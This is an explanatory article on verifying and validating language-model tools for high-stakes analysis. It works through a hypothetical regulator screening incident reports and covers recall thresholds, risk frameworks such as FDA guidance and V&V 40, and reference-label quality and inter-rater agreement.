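# Verification and validation of natural language processing systems used for high-stakes analysis

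## What verification and validation mean for a language tool

Natural language processing (NLP) is the use of computers to work with human language, such as by sorting, translating or summarising documents, extracting facts from them or answering questions about them. Verification and validation are two ways of checking an NLP tool before anyone relies on it. Verification checks whether the tool conforms to its specification, the written account of what it must do. Validation checks whether the tool is good enough for its intended use, meaning the specific task, documents, users and decision proposed for it. Both terms come from engineering and are much older than today's language models.

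In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the distinction as two questions, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. His formal definitions, given in UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), are narrower. Verification compares the product of each phase of development with the requirements from the phase before, and validation compares the finished software with the software requirements. A tool could therefore pass validation even if its requirements were wrong. Suppose a hospital needs to find every report of a harmed patient, but asks for software that finds every report containing the word "injury". Software that does this is valid by the formal definition, even though it is the wrong product for the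 hospital. Boehm's validation question is the better guide for language tools, because much of the trouble with them comes from the gap between the words in a document and what the reader needs to know.

Analysis is high-stakes when a missed or misread document can do serious harm and nobody is likely to catch the error in time. Lawyers use language models for legal research, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan et al., 2023) lists a lawyer who gave a court fabricated cases as precedents among the bad consequences so far. Cancer registries in the United States use NLP software to identify which pathology reports from laboratories describe a cancer the registry must record. If the software misses a report, the patient may not be counted.

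The intelligence example is a research programme, so it is evidence of what agencies wanted, not of what they now run. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) describe BETTER, a programme at the US intelligence research agency IARPA to build tools that extract information from text so that analysts can triage and retrieve documents. They propose holding machine output to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which already binds human analysts and requires them, among other things, to describe the quality of their sources and the uncertainty of their judgments. They also warn that summaries of multiple documents are not very repeatable, and that users should check the source before relying on one.

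Omissions are harder to test for than fabrications. Opposing counsel can look up a fabricated precedent because it appears in the text, but when the software fails to select a pathology report, nothing in the output shows that it is missing. The example that follows mainly concerns omissions.

### The parts of a tool and what to check in each

A safety regulator that receives 100,000 incident reports might buy a tool to identify the serious ones for its staff to read. The tool is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to produce more text, but it also has other parts. Document intake converts emails, forms and scanned pages into plain text. Retrieval finds related material, such as the regulator's current definition of "serious", and adds it to the model's input. The prompt is the standing instruction for what the model should decide. Output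 handling converts the model's answer into a flag in the regulator's database. A fault in any of these parts can cause the tool to miss a serious report even when the model works correctly.

Engineers who build simulations, programs that imitate a real system such as a factory or a queue, have a way to divide up the checking of such a layered system. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012) separates four checks, each with a counterpart in the regulator's tool.

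| Sargent's check | What it asks of a simulation | What it asks of the incident-report tool |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual model validation | Are the underlying theories and assumptions correct, and is the representation reasonable for the purpose? | Can anyone tell from the text of a report whether the incident was serious? Does the prompt define "serious" as the regulator does? |
| Computerized model verification | Is the programming correct? | Does intake read every page? Does retrieval fetch the current definition? Does output handling record the answer the model gave? |
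| Operational validation | Are the outputs accurate enough for the purpose, across the conditions in which people will use the model? | Does the tool find enough of the serious reports, across all the kinds of report that arrive? |
| Data validity | Are the data for building and testing the model adequate and correct? | Do the test reports resemble the real ones, and are the answers attached to them right? |

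These concepts, developed for simulations, fit a language model imperfectly in one respect. Sargent notes in another paper that a simulation is a structural model, which contains the logical and causal relationships of the real system, whereas an empirical model comes purely from data. A language model is empirical. Nobody at the supplier coded a theory of what makes an incident serious, so there is no such theory to review. Conceptual validation has to examine the parts that people did write down, which are the definition of the task, the prompt and the choice of material to retrieve. Likewise, verification can confirm that the software loads the right model and passes it the right text, but it cannot compare the model's inner workings with a design, since no design at that level exists. One of the schools of validation that Sargent lists is "positive economics", which requires only that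 a model's outcomes be correct, regardless of its assumptions or structure. Testers are more or less limited to that approach for the language model at the centre of the tool, but they can also examine the assumptions and structure of everything around it.

Much of the rest of Sargent's scheme also applies to language tools. A model is valid only for a particular purpose and set of conditions, so a tool that works on typed English reports may be invalid for handwritten ones. The required accuracy should be set at or near the start of development, and for high-stakes work it should depend on the harm an error could do. The team must verify and validate the model again after any change, including a reworded prompt. Sargent also distinguishes two ways a validity test can go wrong. The "model builder's risk" is the chance of rejecting a valid model. The "model user's risk", which he insists on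 keeping small, is the chance of accepting an invalid one.

He also says that attempts at validation often fail because of problems with data, and that high confidence is usually not possible without records of how the real system behaved. The regulator has the same problem if nobody knows which of last year's reports were serious.

### Recall, precision and accuracy

Suppose the regulator does know that 2,000 of the 100,000 reports are serious. The prevalence (the share of all documents that belong to the class sought) is then 2%. The tool flags 2,600 reports, and staff read them all and find that 1,800 are serious. A two-by-two table called a confusion matrix summarizes the results.

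| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 800 | 2,600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,200 | 97,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of the documents sought that the tool finds. In the "Serious" column, this is 1,800 ÷ 2,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the class sought. In the "Flagged" row, this is 1,800 ÷ 2,600, or about 69%. Accuracy is the share of all documents that the tool classifies correctly, counting both the serious reports it flagged and the harmless ones it did not flag. This is (1,800 + 97,200) ÷ 100,000, or 99%.

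Accuracy can be misleading when serious reports are rare. Of the regulator's 100,000 reports, 2,000 are serious. A tool that flagged nothing would be right about the other 98,000, giving it 98% accuracy but zero recall. The regulator's real tool finds 1,800 of the serious incidents, yet its accuracy is 99%, only one percentage point higher.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of error a tool makes. The regulator's tool makes 1,000 errors: 200 misses and 800 false alarms. A rival that missed 1,000 serious reports but raised no false alarms would have the same 99% accuracy, with perfect precision and 50% recall. The difference matters to a regulator because staff read the flagged reports and can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. Nobody reads the other 97,400, so each of the 200 misses stays missed unless the incident comes to light in some other way. When the class sought is rare,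 accuracy mostly measures how well a tool recognises the documents that nobody wanted, so a supplier who quotes only accuracy gives the buyer very little information.

None of this shows whether the tool is valid. Whether 90% recall is enough depends on what happens to people in the 200 missed incidents and on what the regulator would do without the tool. If staff would otherwise read a random tenth of the reports, they would find about 200 serious ones, so the tool looks very good by comparison, but it may not if they would otherwise read all 100,000 carefully.

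### What a test set leaves untested

Every number in the table comes from running documents through the tool and comparing its output with known answers. This is black-box evaluation, in which the tester looks at inputs and outputs and ignores how the tool works internally. In 2001, when this was the normal practice in NLP, Barr and Klavans asked in *Verification and Validation of Language Processing Systems* whether it amounts to verification and validation. They concluded that it covers validation and part of verification.

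These definitions of verification and validation come from work on expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgment by applying hand-written rules. In that field, validation means ensuring that the system's output is equivalent to that of human experts given the same inputs. Verification means ensuring that the system conforms to its specification and that its knowledge is consistent and complete. Knowledge is consistent if it contains no redundancies, conflicts or circular chains, and complete if every fact is used, no rule is missing and every conclusion can be reached.

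Barr and Klavans then reviewed how NLP researchers evaluated systems. Some evaluations compared rival systems, some tested whether a system was fit for its purpose, and some looked for where it failed. All of these compared actual results with expected results supplied by people, so all of them are forms of validation. Researchers could also check conformity to the specification by building a test set from it. None of the usual evaluations examined consistency or completeness.

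The reason is that people choose test documents to represent the subject matter. Barr and Klavans argued that such a set tests the linguistic assumptions behind the system but can never completely test the system as built. For example, the regulator's tool might use a separate intake routine for reports longer than fifty pages, and that routine might drop the last page. A test set with no reports that long would never trigger the fault, however many thousands of reports it held. Barr and Klavans concluded that a developer may not need a larger test set, only different cases in it, added one after another until the tests have exercised the whole system.

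The paper contains little evidence, because Barr and Klavans were in the early stages of their experiments and reported what they expected to find. They had picked a commercial package to measure how much of an indexing program's C code a set of tests would run. No suitable tool existed for another component, which was built from text-matching patterns, so they planned to write one. Still, the argument needs little experimental support, since a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs. It applies today to intake, retrieval and output handling, all of which contain ordinary code. It is far less clear what it would mean to cover a neural network in the same sense.

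The standard of equivalence to a human expert has held up less well. It was always a little imprecise. Barr and Klavans observed that in language processing the "expert" can often be any user of language in the relevant setting, and that whether a response counts as correct may depend on who is judging. But with an expert system, testers could also inspect the rules. A tester who found that a medical program agreed with doctors on test cases could see which rules had produced the answers and check the remaining rules for gaps and contradictions. Agreement on the test cases, together with a rule base free of such faults, gave some reason to expect agreement on untested cases.

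A general language model has no rule base to inspect. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which Huang and colleagues say usually number more than ten billion. They judge that methods which take those parameters as input will not work well in practice at this scale, and direct researchers towards black-box methods instead. Evaluators therefore have to rely on agreement on the test cases alone, and have nothing else to justify extending that result to untried cases.

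They also point out that a language model can give different outputs when tested twice on the same input. There may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether the tool is "equivalent to an expert, given the same inputs" on a single report. If the tool flags a certain report on nine runs out of ten, a tester can only describe how often it agrees with the expert, and measuring that takes repeated runs of the test set.

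Comparing a tool with an expert also requires choosing the expert. A program for diagnosing infections had an obvious human counterpart, but a general model can be tried on almost any text task, so the comparison is meaningful only once the buyer has chosen a task. Even then, equal scores can conceal different kinds of errors. A tired reader at the regulator might overlook a serious incident on page nine but is unlikely to invent one, as the lawyer's research tool invented precedents. A strict test of equivalence also marks the tool down when it is right and the expert is wrong. Agreement with experts is therefore better treated as evidence about whether a tool is good enough for its intended use than as the definition of good enough.

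### The draft international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been trying to agree on a common way to divide this work. Their document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, covers the verification and validation of all AI systems. The text that went to a vote in July 2025 separates testing from "V&V analysis", which complements testing and consists of formal methods, simulation and evaluation (ISO, 2025).

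For the regulator's tool, testing might include giving the intake stage a sixty-page scanned report and checking that it produces sixty pages of text. Formal methods would use mathematics to prove that a property holds in every case, for instance that output handling never discards an answer without recording an error. Simulation would send an artificial surge of reports, like the one that might follow a rail crash, through the tool and on to the staff who read the flags. Evaluation would cover the two-by-two table, analysis of precision and recall, benchmarking, acceptance trials with users, and checks for change after deployment.

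The approaches are not equally useful for a language tool. ISO covers formal methods in the most detail, but its draft notes that proving even basic properties of a deep neural network is computationally hard, so any practical method trades precision against the size of network it can handle. Its worked example is an image classifier that must still recognise a dog when the picture gets slightly darker, and nobody knows how to state "finds the serious incidents" as a property in that form. The section on simulation concentrates on physical systems such as self-driving cars. A language tool must therefore be checked mostly through testing and evaluation. The distinction between those two is partly a matter of labelling, since completing the table requires running the tool on reports whose answers are known.

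ISO had not published ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 by August 2026. The first draft went back to the committee after the vote in October 2025. A second draft reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to the project record (ISO, 2026). ISO's catalogue still listed the document as under development in June, and in August the web store of the American National Standards Institute offered the second draft as the most recent version. The companion part on testing was published in November 2025. It adapts an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and selects test techniques according to risk (ISO, 2025). Two projects closer to language tools, ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating NLP systems and a further part of the 42119 series on prompt-based text systems, were also unfinished in June. A supplier who claimed conformity with ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 that summer was therefore referring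 to a draft, which does not prescribe any single approach for all AI systems.

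## Setting the intended use and the pass criteria

The safety regulator's request to "find the serious reports" comes with no written definition of "serious", unlike payroll software, which usually has a specification because a tax authority has already written the rules it must follow. Staff may all feel that they can recognize a serious incident, but still be unsure whether to count a scaffold that collapsed at night with nobody underneath.

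Developers build traditional software for particular functions, but a large language model has no single function, as Chandrasekaran, Mayer, Frase and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*. Only the buyer can define the intended use, because it can't be inferred from the model.

In *Living up to standards* (2003), King argued that ISO's standards for evaluating software apply to NLP as much as to other software. Their foundation is a detailed statement of what the evaluator requires of the product, which the evaluator writes very early, before choosing any metric. King also stressed that a raw score means nothing by itself. For example, schools in Geneva mark examinations from 1 to 6, and a newcomer cannot tell whether 1 or 6 is the best mark. Because quality depends on particular needs, no general rule can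 define a satisfactory score, so each evaluation has to set its own.

### Writing down the intended use

For an analytical task, the statement should cover the question the analysis must answer, the documents in and out of scope, the output, the users, the decision the output will inform, and the cases in which the tool must decline to answer. Buyers can easily forget those cases. A tool with no instruction about blank scans may well label one "not serious" because the page contains no sign of anything serious.

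The regulator could use the same tool in two ways. Assessors could read only the reports that the tool flags, or they could read every report and use the tool only to set the order.

| | Screening | Ordering the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the report describe an incident that killed or badly injured someone, or easily could have? | The same |
| In scope | Typed reports in English, including scanned pages and attachments | The same |
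| Out of scope | Handwritten reports and other languages, which go straight to assessors | The same |
| Output | A flag or no flag | A place in the queue |
| Users | Trained assessors | The same |
| Decision | Whether anyone reads the report | How soon an assessor reads the report |
| When to decline | If pages are missing or illegible, the tool sends the report to an assessor | If pages are missing or illegible, the tool puts the report at the front |
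| Working limit | Assessors can read 3,000 flagged or declined reports in every 100,000 | Assessors finish the queue within five working days |

The wording of the question settles the scaffold case, which could easily have killed someone. The limit of 3,000 matters because a tool that flagged or declined every report would have perfect recall without saving anyone any work.

### How much evidence the use demands

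In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much testing a computer model of a medical device needs. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes its steps. A team using the standard first states the question of interest, which is the specific decision or concern. It then defines the context of use, V&V 40's term for intended use, by describing the model's role in answering the question and listing the other evidence available.

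Next the team assesses model risk, the possibility that the model will lead to a wrong conclusion and so to harm. Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The team sets goals for the evidence in proportion to the risk, and plans verification and validation to meet them. Finally, it judges applicability, which is how closely the tests resembled the real use. For example, a model of bone growth around a hip implant may have passed its tests on synthetic bone in a laboratory, but patients' bones vary in shape and condition. The regulator would have the same problem if it tested its tool only on tidy reports from large companies.

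V&V 40 leaves the judgement of risk to the organisation that uses the model. NASA's equivalent standard instead prescribes a level of checking for each level of risk, according to NAFEMS's *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*. V&V 40 is therefore easier to apply to a new field such as language, but a buyer who wants a tool to pass can also more easily rate the risk as low.

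*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies three steps from V&V 40 to AI: define the question of interest, define the context of use and assess the risk. It adds four more: plan the evidence, carry out the plan, document the results and any deviations from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate. It covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. One of its examples is processing reports of bad reactions to drugs already on sale, which is similar to what the incident-report tool does.

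The draft gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks photographs of vials for the right fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch. That lowers the model's influence, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

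By this reasoning, the screening use is high-risk because a wrong answer can leave a dangerous site uninspected, and the decision not to read a report depends on the tool alone. Using the tool to order the queue has the same consequence rating, because the FDA rates consequence by the question, regardless of how people use the model. But the tool has little influence in this use, because an assessor reads every report within a week.

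Reading a sample of the unflagged reports reduces the risk of screening less than sampling reduces the vial manufacturer's risk. If a sample shows that a whole batch of vials is faulty, the manufacturer can hold the batch back. A sample of reports can show that the tool misses too much, but most of the people behind the missed reports are still waiting for someone to read them.

For high-risk models, the draft calls for stricter performance criteria and fuller documentation. It also calls for confidence intervals (ranges that express the uncertainty in a result) on every performance estimate and, if people work with the model, a test of the people and the model together. Another item is a description of the data used to pre-train the model, which may be impossible to provide. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe government buyers who purchase a finished product, know nothing about its training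 and get one chance to test it before they commit. Such a buyer can partly compensate with a harder test, or can give the tool less influence.

The FDA's document was still a draft in 2026, and even a final version would only make recommendations. The agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists it alongside ten guiding principles that FDA officials developed with the European Medicines Agency and published in January 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work.

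US supervisors set out a version of this approach for banks in 2011, in a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced that letter on 17 April 2026. The new guidance scales checking to a model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the output) with purpose (for example, meeting a legal requirement). Unlike the FDA's draft, which expressly excludes risk intrinsic to the model, it also counts inherent risk, such as the model's complexity and the quality of its inputs. If a bank replaced a keyword filter with a language model and changed nothing else, the risk would rise under the Federal Reserve's scheme but not under the FDA's.

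The FDA's version seems better for setting a threshold, because a missed report does the same harm whether the software was simple or complicated. Complexity is a good reason to look harder for faults, but not to change how many are tolerable.

SR 26-2 is of limited direct use to buyers of language tools. It sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing quickly. The bank agencies plan to request information on both, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The guidance does not cover a large language model that a bank uses to screen complaints, but the bank can still apply the principles.

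### Turning the cost of errors into a threshold

None of these frameworks gives a figure for recall. V&V 40 does attach numbers to some comparisons. For example, Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, assessed one computer model of titanium plates for broken ribs for two uses. They required the simulation to match bench tests to within 5% where it would be the only evidence for a design change, and to within 10% where it would supplement physical tests. These percentages do not carry over to language tools, because a 5% error in a plate's stiffness is a small deviation in one prediction, whereas a tool that misses 5% of 2,000 serious reports misses 100 of them entirely.

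The regulator can start by deciding how much assessor time it would spend to find one more serious report. Assessors read 2,600 flagged reports and find 1,800 serious ones, or about 1.4 readings for each serious report. The 97,400 unflagged reports contain another 200 serious ones, so assessors would have to read 487 reports on average to find each one. At six minutes a reading, that would take about 49 hours.

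That average overstates how much further searching needs to cost, because the reports the tool almost flagged probably contain a higher proportion of serious incidents than the rest. Suppose the tool gives each report an accurate probability *p* of being serious. If a reading costs *c* and a missed serious report costs *L*, an assessor should read the report whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If a miss costs as much as 500 readings, any report with more than a 1-in-500 chance of being serious is worth reading.

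The regulator can use the same weighing of misses against reading effort to set a minimum recall, once it says what it would do without the tool. Suppose assessors would otherwise read all 100,000 reports and find 95% of the serious ones, missing 100. Let one miss be as bad as *k* readings, and measure the total loss in readings. Reading everything then gives a loss of 100,000 + 100*k*. With the tool, the loss is 2,600 + 2,000(1 − *r*)*k*, where *r* is recall, assuming that assessors recognise every serious report the tool flags and that the number of flags stays at 2,600. The tool gives the smaller loss when *r* is greater than 0.95 − 48.7/*k*.

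| Cost of one missed report, in readings | Recall above which the tool is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 200 | 71% |
| 500 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 93% |

A regulator that settles on 85% recall is therefore treating a missed serious incident as roughly equal to 500 readings, or 50 hours of an assessor's time. That value may be too low. At 85% recall, the tool would miss 300 serious reports where assessors would have missed 100. The regulator would save the hours, but other people would bear the extra harm. The case for 85% is stronger if assessors spend the saved hours inspecting dangerous sites. The regulator's leadership should make this decision, rather than leaving testers to pick a round number.

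The calculation also helps with the choice between a fixed target, parity with current practice and improvement over the existing process. If missing a serious report would do so much harm that reading time no longer matters, the formula gives parity, and the tool must match the assessors' 95%. Parity is a natural standard where people already read everything with care. But the regulator would have to measure how well its assessors do, and they may not agree with one another. If they found only 70% of serious reports, the tool would need to find only 70% to meet the standard.

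Requiring only an improvement on current practice sets a much lower bar. If assessors now read a random tenth of the reports and find about 200 serious ones, a tool with 15% recall would find 300. When the reports would otherwise go unread, it would be unreasonable to reject a tool merely for being imperfect. Still, people may treat an unflagged report as cleared, which they would not do with an unread one, so a weak tool can make the regulator more confident while adding little to its knowledge. For high-stakes screening, a fixed target is usually the best choice, provided the regulator records the comparison and costs used to set it.

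For screening, the regulator requires the lower 95% confidence limit on recall to be at least 85%, within the limit of 3,000 flagged or declined reports. The lower limit is the bottom of the range of recall values that fit the test results reasonably well, so a tool that scores exactly 85% on the test reports fails. A tool whose true recall is below 85% would pass at most about one time in twenty, which limits what Sargent called the model user's risk. The supplier bears the risk that a tool with a true recall of, say, 87% fails because the test was small.

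The pass criterion for ordering the queue is much lower. Validation would only need to show that assessors reach serious reports sooner, on average, than they do when reading in order of arrival. A tool with 60% recall might pass that test easily, and it would be reasonable to use it.

### Where pass criteria fail

A criterion is of little use if the team can change it after seeing the results, because any tool can then pass. If the tool's lower limit comes out at 82% and someone then argues that 80% was always the sensible figure, the regulator should not lower the criterion and keep the same use. The FDA's draft lists better responses: bring in other evidence so that the model has less influence, test more rigorously or add development data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. For example, the regulator could use the tool to order the queue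 instead of screening, under the criterion already written for that use.

Having several criteria can unintentionally create the same freedom. Besides the 5% limit, Park and Lee had a second test, which they called the final validation criterion. Under this test, the gap between simulation and experiment should lie within the estimated uncertainty. Two of the five outputs missed it, one by more than a factor of two, but Park and Lee accepted the model because all five were within 5%. The decision is defensible because their plan had allowed for agreement on key comparisons without agreement on all, but it leaves unclear what the second test could have ruled out. King advised settling in advance how the results combine, and treating failure on a critical requirement as overall failure, whatever the other scores are.

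An average can also hide poor performance on a critical subgroup. Suppose that members of the public, who do not use the industry's vocabulary, wrote 100 of the 2,000 serious reports. The tool finds 20 of those and 1,780 of the other 1,900. Overall recall is still 90%, but recall for the public's reports is only 20%. If those reports often describe dangers that companies have not disclosed, the regulator needs to set a separate minimum recall for them, and must write it down before the test so that the test set includes enough of these reports.

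Even a well-chosen criterion covers only the use the regulator wrote it for. The Federal Reserve warns that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if people misapply it, and advises further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. Someone at the regulator might see no harm in publishing the number of flags as the year's count of serious incidents, but the published count would be 2,600 when the true figure is 2,000.

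A use can also change without anyone proposing it. The ordering tool is low-risk only while assessors read the whole queue. If the regulator loses staff and the backlog grows until nobody reaches the last few thousand reports, the tool's ordering determines which reports go unread, but the tool has passed only the test for ordering a queue.

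## Producing the reference answers

The regulator's criterion for screening is a minimum recall, which nobody can calculate without knowing which of the test reports are serious. Somebody therefore has to read and label each report to produce the reference answers, against which testers score the tool's output. Many researchers call these labels "ground truth", a term that somewhat overstates their accuracy. The people who write them overlook things, get tired and disagree with one another, and their mistakes affect the tool's score.

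### The labelling procedure

The work starts with written labelling rules. The regulator has already defined a serious incident in one sentence, but its reviewers will need more detail. They may not know whether to count a gas leak in an empty building, or an accident that the writer of the report only heard about. If the rules don't cover such cases, each reviewer ends up answering a slightly different question. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, saw this happen when they asked search researchers to judge which passages were relevant to short queries that came with no explanation. Agreement was barely better than chance on a query about types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, in cerebral palsy. One judge imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, and another a reader who already knew the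 medical terms.

Piloting the labelling rules on a small batch of reports exposes gaps before anyone has labelled thousands. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) advises filling the batch with difficult cases. It also advises repeating the pilot with the people who will do the main labelling, since the managers who wrote the rules may rely on knowledge they never wrote down. Of the 314 papers it reviewed on language datasets that people had labelled or checked, only 22% mentioned a pilot, though some of the others may have run one without reporting it.

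For the main labelling, at least two qualified people read every report independently. The second reading catches slips, and independence stops a confident reviewer from swaying the other. At the regulator, a qualified reader is an experienced assessor who can recognise a dangerous site from a dull description.

The reviewers must also work without seeing the tool's output. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, and showed some of them suggestions from a language model. GPT-4's output had an average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of 0.47 when measured against the labels of unaided workers, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. These workers were not specialists and the themes were open to interpretation,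 so trained assessors might be harder to sway. But *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that experts' agreement with a model rose from 44% to 72% once they saw its suggestions. Agreement between reviewers can't be used to detect this problem, because reviewers who follow the same suggestions agree more with each other.

The team measures agreement between the reviewers before anyone resolves their differences, because the resolved labels no longer show where they disagreed. If agreement is poor, the team revises the labeling rules. Otherwise a third, more senior person decides the disputed reports without knowing who chose which label, so that a reviewer's rank or persistence doesn't affect the decision. Some teams use a majority vote instead, which is quicker but can overrule the only person who understands the hazard. For example, if five people read a report of a chlorine smell and only the one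 who has worked at a water plant calls it serious, that person may well be right. An adjudicator who reads only the disputed reports won't see mistakes that both reviewers made, so somebody should also check a random sample of the labels on which they agreed.

Finally, the team freezes the answers before running the tool, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. People will still find errors later. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that developers copy frozen labels into new benchmarks, errors included, so the team needs a way to issue corrections to a frozen set. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected a standard test of choosing a word's meaning in context. They publish numbered versions and never edit an old one, so anyone can tell which answers produced a given score.

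Corrections can be biased too. If the supplier challenges only the labels that count against its tool, every successful challenge raises the score, while errors that favour the tool remain. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their set, because they reviewed only labels that language models disputed. The regulator can reduce this bias by rechecking some of the reports on which the tool and the reference answers agree.

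### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers at the regulator label 1,000 reports. They both call 12 serious, split on 16 and both reject 972.

| | B: serious | B: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: serious | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: not serious | 8 | 972 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Their raw agreement is 984 ÷ 1,000, or 98.4%. This is only slightly higher than the roughly 96.1% expected from two people who each picked 20 reports at random and called them serious, because both would label nearly every report not serious.

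Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this example, chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0232 ÷ 0.0392, or about 0.59.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For these reviewers it is 1 − 0.016 ÷ 0.0392, again about 0.59. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it allows for more than two reviewers, missing labels and ordered scales such as "minor, serious, fatal".

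Kappa can fall when the class sought is rare, even if the reviewers are just as skilled. Suppose two reviewers each catch 95% of serious reports and wrongly call 0.5% of the others serious, and their errors are independent. If 2% of the reports are serious, the reviewers agree on 98.8% of them and kappa is 0.75. If half are serious, they agree on 94.8% and kappa is 0.89. When nearly every report is harmless, chance agreement is already so high that a few disagreements make up much of the small gap between chance and perfect agreement. Kappas from test sets with very different prevalence are therefore not comparable. The experts who labelled the research-assistant benchmark *ADRA-Bank* (2025) agreed on 96% of items before adjudication, less often than the regulator's reviewers, but their kappa was 0.89.

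A kappa for a rare class also depends on very few documents. If the regulator's reviewers had both said "serious" on four of the 16 reports they disagreed about, kappa would have been 0.72 instead of 0.59. It is therefore worth publishing the whole table and measuring agreement separately for each class. Agreement on the serious class is twice the number of reports that both reviewers called "serious", divided by the total number of "serious" labels they gave, or 24 ÷ 40 = 60%. Agreement on the other class, calculated the same way, is 99.2%. These figures show more clearly than kappa that the reviewers have trouble agreeing on which reports are serious, and those are the reports that matter.

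Klie and colleagues list several scales for judging agreement, which differ on whether 0.59 is acceptable. One calls any kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", while Krippendorff regarded labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. Klie and colleagues consider all such boundaries arbitrary. There are only 16 splits, so the regulator would learn more by reading them. Even high agreement would not prove the labels correct, since two reviewers can consistently apply the same bad rule.

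### What faulty references do to a score

Suppose reviewers label all 100,000 reports. They catch 95% of the 2,000 serious ones, which is 1,900, and mislabel 0.5% of the 98,000 others, which is 490. The reference answers then contain 2,390 "serious" reports. A perfect tool flags the 2,000 truly serious reports, of which 1,900 match the reference answers. Its measured precision is 1,900 ÷ 2,000, or 95%, but its measured recall is 1,900 ÷ 2,390, or about 79%, which fails the regulator's 85% criterion even though the tool made no mistakes.

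The regulator's actual tool would suffer in the same way if its errors were unrelated to the reviewers' errors.

| | Perfect tool | Regulator's tool |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 100% | 90% |
| Measured recall | 79% | 72% |
| True precision | 100% | 69% |
| Measured precision | 95% | 66% |

Most of the loss in measured recall comes from the smaller error rate, 0.5%, because harmless reports are so numerous that these errors make up about a fifth of the reports labelled serious. Correcting them takes little work. If a careful third person rereads only the 2,390 reports labelled serious and removes the 490 mistakes, the perfect tool's measured recall returns to 100%.

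That check doesn't recover the 100 serious reports that the reviewers missed. A second independent reviewer protects better against such misses. Two reviewers with these error rates would both miss only about five of the 2,000 serious reports. They would disagree on another 190, which would go to the adjudicator along with about 975 disagreements over harmless reports. In practice, they would miss more of the same reports, because an illegible page or an unfamiliar chemical name is likely to mislead both.

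Faulty reference answers can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose that, out of 2,000 serious reports, the reviewers miss 100 and the tool misses the same 100 plus another 100. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, the reference answers contain 1,900 serious reports, of which the tool finds 1,800. Its measured recall is about 95%, but its true recall is 90%. Shared errors like these are likely when reviewers have seen the tool's output or when another language model produced the labels.

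### How consistent people are

The 95% in that example may be optimistic. US litigation offers some of the best evidence, because each side must give the other the documents relevant to its requests, and lawyers have traditionally found them by reading everything. When Verizon bought MCI, 225 attorneys spent about four months labelling 1.6 million documents for the Department of Justice. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread the same random sample of 5,000. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) reports that the two teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents, with a kappa of 0.24. The attorneys had labelled 488 of the 5,000 as relevant. Measured against those labels, the teams had recall of 49% and 54%, and both had precision below 20%. A tool that only matched the reviewers would have fallen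 far short of 85% recall.

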